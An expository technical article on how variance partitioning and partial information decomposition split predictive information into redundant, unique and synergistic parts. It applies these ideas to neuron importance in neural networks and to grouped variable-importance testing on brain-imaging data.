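The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) explains variance partitioning using overlapping sets, with the intersection representing the shared part. This picture is easy to understand but can mislead, because the shared part can be negative, unlike the size of an intersection.

In the noise-cancelling example, $X_1$ alone explains 0.5 of the signal's variance, $X_2$ alone explains none, and the pair explains all of it. The shared part is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. The unique parts are 1 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$, so $X_1$ appears to contribute more uniquely than it explains alone. This happens because each unique part includes the entire gain from combining the two units, and the negative shared part corrects for counting that gain twice. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*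 (2025) reports that such suppression effects probably inflated some of its estimates of unique variance.

A negative shared part doesn't require a unit that carries only noise. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, gives a general formula for two Gaussian sources. If both units have a correlation of $a$ with the signal and a correlation of $b$ with each other, it simplifies to

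$$\text{shared} = \frac{2a^2b}{1+b}$$

The shared part then has the same sign as $b$. Suppose two units each explain 30% of the signal's variance and their correlation is −0.2. Their errors tend to cancel, so together they explain 75%, and the shared part is −15%.

The shared part also depends on whether it is measured in explained variance or in bits. If the units are uncorrelated, it is zero in explained variance but negative in bits. For example, two uncorrelated units that each explain a quarter of the variance carry 0.21 bits individually and 0.50 bits together, 0.08 more than the sum. Barrett attributes this difference to the logarithm in the definition of information and suggests that variance may be the better measure for Gaussian variables.

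### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, argued that such amounts become negative because they mix redundancy with synergy. They proposed partial information decomposition, which separates the two. For a pair of units, it has four parts: redundant information $R$, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, and synergistic information $Y$. These must satisfy

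$$I(S;X_1) = R + U_1$$

$$I(S;X_2) = R + U_2$$

$$I(S;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + Y$$

The data determine the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

$$R - Y = I(S;X_1) + I(S;X_2) - I(S;X_1,X_2)$$

The equations fix the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the size of either. If you add a tenth of a bit to both and subtract a tenth from each unique part, all three equations still hold. To get a single answer, a researcher has to add a definition, usually of redundancy.

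The simplest definition of redundancy is the smaller of $I(S;X_1)$ and $I(S;X_2)$. In the two-copy model, each unit alone carries 1.73 bits and the pair carries 2.20 bits. This definition therefore gives 1.73 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.47 bits of synergy.

Barrett proved that several other definitions give this same answer when the units and a single target variable are jointly Gaussian. These definitions all assume that redundancy depends only on how each unit separately relates to the target.

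Another definition, $I_{\text{dep}}$, does depend on the relation between the units. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, give its formula for Gaussian variables, in which redundancy is the larger of two amounts. The first is the difference $R - Y$ from the equation above, and the second is the information the units would have about each other if the signal were the only link between them. In the two-copy model, the signal is the only link, and both amounts are 1.26 bits.

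| Method | Shared or redundant | Unique to $X_1$ | Unique to $X_2$ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance partitioning (share of variance) | 0.866 | 0.043 | 0.043 | not separated |
| Minimum information (bits) | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| $I_{\text{dep}}$ (bits) | 1.26 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Both definitions agree that a second copy adds 0.47 bits. They disagree about whether this information belongs to the copy or to the pair.

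Both answers have good arguments. The two units relate to the signal in exactly the same way, so reading only $X_1$ is as useful on average, for any task involving the signal, as reading only $X_2$. On this view, neither unit offers anything that the other lacks, and the extra information comes from averaging, which requires both. But each unit has its own noise, so on any given trial, someone who has already read $X_2$ still learns something new about the signal from $X_1$. It therefore also seems reasonable to call that information unique to $X_1$.

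### When the definition changes the conclusion

The minimum-information definition can assign two units the same redundancy whether their errors are identical or independent, which is awkward for research on duplicated signals. For example, two units that each identify the animal correctly on nine trials in ten carry 0.53 bits each. Together they carry 0.53 bits if they always make the same errors and 0.74 bits if their errors are independent. The definition assigns 0.53 bits of redundancy in both cases and counts the extra 0.21 bits in the second case as synergy. $I_{\text{dep}}$ gives 0.53 bits of redundancy when the errors are the same and 0.32 when they are independent.

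Two further examples show why the mutual information terms can't separate shared from unique information. Suppose the target has two bits, one for whether a cat or a dog appears and one for which side of the screen it is on.

- In one system, $X_1$ carries the animal and $X_2$ carries the side.
- In another, both units carry the animal. Each also carries a random bit, and the animal is on the left exactly when the two random bits match.

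In both systems, each unit alone carries one bit about the target and the pair carries two. The minimum-information definition gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy for both systems, which is right for the second but strange for the first, where the units have nothing in common. The formulas of variance partitioning, applied to bits instead of variance, give one unique bit per unit and nothing shared, which is correct only for the first system. Van Santen and colleagues analyse equivalent cases and show that $I_{\text{dep}}$ distinguishes them, because it also uses the joint distribution of the two units.

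Some conclusions hold under every definition. Van Santen and colleagues restate an earlier result that, if no part may be negative, redundancy must lie between two limits:

$$\max(0,\, R - Y) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min\big(I(S;X_1),\, I(S;X_2)\big)$$

For the two noisy copies, the redundant information is between 1.26 and 1.73 bits. A researcher can therefore say that most of the pair's 2.20 bits are redundant, but can't say whether either copy has unique information or whether the pair has synergy.

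In the noise-cancelling pair, redundancy must be zero under any definition, because $X_2$ alone carries no information about the signal. Applying the same equations to shares of variance gives 0.5 unique to $X_1$, nothing unique to $X_2$ and 0.5 synergistic. The shared part of −0.5 was therefore zero redundancy minus 0.5 of synergy.

### From two units to many

Variance partitioning with $n$ units splits the explained variance into $2^n - 1$ parts, one for each group of units that could share it. Ten units give 1,023 parts. Partial information decomposition needs far more, because its parts also describe combinations of units. With three units, one part is the information available either from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ and $X_3$ together. Each part corresponds to a list of such alternatives, none of which contains another.

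| Units | Parts in variance partitioning | Parts in partial information decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that these counts follow the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, and that the calculations become too complex with more than a few features.

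The identity property requires redundancy to equal the two units' mutual information when the target is the pair of units itself. This rules out the strange result for the animal and the side. With two units, some definitions satisfy this property and also keep every part nonnegative. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no definition in Williams and Beer's framework can guarantee both for three or more units.

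Researchers therefore often use shortcuts instead of the full decomposition. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) lists several, such as calculating only the parts of interest or using O-information, a single number that measures the balance between redundancy and synergy in a whole set. O-information can be zero even when redundancy and synergy are both large, because they cancel out.

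Another shortcut treats one unit as the first source and merges all the others into the second, which brings the number of parts back to four. With ten noisy copies, one unit alone carries 1.73 bits, the other nine together carry 3.25, and all ten carry 3.33. Between 1.65 and 1.73 bits of the unit's information are redundant, so the choice of definition affects at most 0.08 bits. However, the result doesn't show which of the other nine units repeat the signal, or how many would be enough.

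### Redundant and synergistic neurons in trained networks

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, made an early case for applying this decomposition to artificial neurons. They trained small image classifiers and ranked each neuron by measures such as its mutual information with the correct class. Without retraining, they then set more and more neurons to zero, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking.

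Mutual information poorly predicted the damage from removing neurons when all the neurons in a network were ranked together. In a network that classified handwritten digits, removing the least informative neurons could do more harm than removing neurons at random. Most of these were in the first layer, where a neuron carries little information about the class by itself but supplies features that the second layer combines. Second-layer neurons were individually more informative, but many seemed redundant. Within a single layer, mutual information usually predicted the damage, at least in networks whose neurons output either zero or a positive number.

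A classifier of small colour photographs lost its ability to classify only after researchers removed about 250 of the 500 neurons in its fourth layer, starting with the highest-ranked. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

Amjad and colleagues use two hypothetical pairs of neurons to explain why no single-neuron measure can be adequate. In the first pair, the neurons always have the same output, so both get a high score even though either could replace the other with adjusted outgoing weights. In the second, each neuron outputs 0 or 1, and the class depends on whether the two outputs differ. Each output is independent of the class and so has zero mutual information with it, but the two together determine the class. Under any definition without negative parts, the decomposition classifies all the information as redundant in the first pair and synergistic in the second.

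They suggest giving little importance to neurons that carry only redundant information. This is sensible when removing one neuron, but a program that applied it to both members of the identical pair would delete the signal. To avoid this, the program would have to recalculate the decomposition after each removal.

*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) applies the decomposition to single neurons in a simple model of memory and treats increasing redundancy as a goal of learning. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to large language models.

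None of these parts shows which neurons a network uses, since the decomposition treats exact copies identically even if one of them has no effect on the output. Van Santen and colleagues likewise say that claims about mechanism need assumptions from outside the observed distribution.

### Scoring a group as one unit

A researcher can remove a whole group of units and record the total loss instead of measuring the overlap between them. The two noisy copies score 0.952 as a group, but the method works only if the group contains every copy. The table shows the loss after dropping different numbers of copies from a ten-copy decoder and refitting the readout.

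| Copies in the group | Group score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.990 |

How a method forms its groups is therefore as important as how it scores them.

Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, extended conditional permutation from single variables to groups. The researcher chooses the groups in advance, for example by grouping all measurements from one type of brain scan. The method shuffles only the part of the group that the variables outside it cannot predict. It doesn't use members of the group to predict each other, so their overlap doesn't lower the group's score. If the group contains both noisy copies and there are no other units, half the damage from this shuffling is 0.952, the same as the loss from removing both copies.

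If a group adds no information beyond the variables outside it, the test should have a 5% chance of falsely declaring it important at the usual threshold. This holds for large samples, provided the predictive model approaches the best possible one quickly enough as the sample grows.

Chamma and colleagues tested conditional permutation on 1,000 simulated samples of 50 variables in ten blocks of five. Variables within a block had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between blocks ranged from 0 to 0.8. The outcome depended on one variable in each of five blocks. With a neural network as the predictor, conditional permutation kept false positives at the 5% target. Ordinary permutation of whole blocks exceeded the target when the blocks were strongly correlated, so grouping alone doesn't remove the need to account for correlation. With a random forest as the predictor, conditional permutation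 came closer to the target than ordinary permutation but still exceeded it at high correlations.

They predicted age for the 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers again, this time scoring groups of variables that earlier researchers had defined. At a strict threshold of 0.001, all but one of the groups of brain measurements were important, as were lifestyle and education. Removing the groups that failed the test did not make the model visibly worse. It still explained about 80% of the variance in age, with an average error of 2.9 years.

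The importance of education shows that it helps predict age even when the brain measurements are available. Older generations often had fewer years of schooling, which alone would make education informative about age, even if it reflected nothing about ageing itself.

### Testing a tree of clusters

When no natural groups exist, the data can suggest them. Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, test groups of many sizes in one analysis:

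1. Start with each variable as its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union increases the variance within clusters the least. The result is a tree with single variables at the bottom and all of them together at the top.
2. Score every cluster in the tree with conditional permutation on held-out data, and test whether the average score across the held-out sets is above zero.
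3. Raise each cluster's p-value, if necessary, to the largest p-value among the clusters that contain it.

Because of the third step, a small cluster can be significant only if every larger cluster that contains it is also significant. The researcher can then follow each branch down to its smallest significant cluster.

Combining $p$ variables into one cluster takes $p-1$ merges, so the tree has $p + (p-1) = 2p-1$ clusters. For 116 brain regions, that means evaluating 231 clusters instead of about $10^{35}$ possible groups.

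The method controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false discovery. This is a stricter standard than controlling each test separately, since a hundred tests of irrelevant groups at the 5% level would produce five false positives on average. Paillard and colleagues meet it by multiplying the p-values by the number of variables. Their proof covers non-overlapping clusters and makes similar assumptions about the predictive model. In simulations with 124 variables and 400 samples, the error rate stayed under control even at very high correlations.

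They applied the method to brain scans from 1,616 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. A classifier used the density of grey matter in 116 regions to tell these groups apart. For distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from mild impairment, the important regions included the hippocampus, where damage is well documented. The left and right caudate nuclei, deep in the brain, were important as a cluster, but neither was significant alone. Their densities had a correlation of 0.84, so each side could largely replace the other in the classifier.

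A method based on Shapley values marked more regions, including all those the tree had found. Paillard and colleagues think many of the extra regions are only associated with the diagnosis and add no information beyond what the other regions provide. That is likely, but the correct answer for these data is unknown.

### When single members still get no credit

The second dataset was more difficult. Electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity from 1,234 healthy people with their eyes open or closed. The researchers measured power at 26 electrodes in 17 frequency bands, giving 442 variables, and every pair had a correlation above 0.9. None of the variables was significant.

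For example, the ten noisy copies have an importance score of 0.990 as a group, but if the tree splits them into two clusters of five, each cluster scores only 0.010.

Paillard and colleagues therefore added a rule that passes a cluster's score down to its two branches, so that the branch scores always add up to the cluster's score. If both branches' own scores are clearly above zero, the rule divides the total in proportion to those scores. If only one is, the weaker branch keeps its small score and the stronger one receives the rest. If neither is, the rule splits the total equally.

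For the two noisy copies, this gives 0.476 each, the same as the Shapley value. In the unused-copy example, the leave-one-out scores are 0.19 for unit 1, which drives the output, and 0 for its copy. If the data can distinguish 0.19 from zero, unit 1 gets all the credit. With noisier data, both scores could fall below the threshold, and the unused copy would get half. The credit each unit receives can therefore depend heavily on sample size.

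With this rule, 55 of the 442 variables became significant, and a model with only those 55 kept 96% of the full model's performance. Most of the importance was near 10 cycles per second at the back of the head, which is encouraging because this activity is known to increase when people close their eyes. However, an equal split adds no evidence about either branch, so a variable can become significant because it belongs to an important cluster. Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee the error rate with this rule, although they observed far fewer false positives than with the Shapley-based method.

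### What grouping costs

A group score doesn't show which member matters. The result for the caudate nuclei could come from a useful signal on the left, on the right or on both sides. In Chamma and colleagues' simulation, a block counted as important if the outcome depended on one of its five variables, so a block could be correctly identified as important even if its other four variables had no effect.

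The result also depends on how the variables are grouped. Chamma and colleagues warn that predefined groups can be uninformative if each contains a few important variables, because every group is then significant. Clusters found from the data may mix different kinds of measurement, which makes a significant result hard to interpret. The clustering can also vary with the sample, so Paillard and colleagues suggest repeating it on random subsets of the data and combining the results.

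Clustering by similarity tends to bring copies together, but choosing a group because it can reproduce the output can include units that played no part in the original response. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, studied methods that look for a small set of neurons able to reproduce a network's response to a picture when all the other neurons are set to zero. They built a search that met this goal while favouring irrelevant neurons. In an image classifier, about 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the intact network and became active only after the search removed others. A published method also selected such neurons without being designed to favour them, at a rate of about 8% with its usual starting values.
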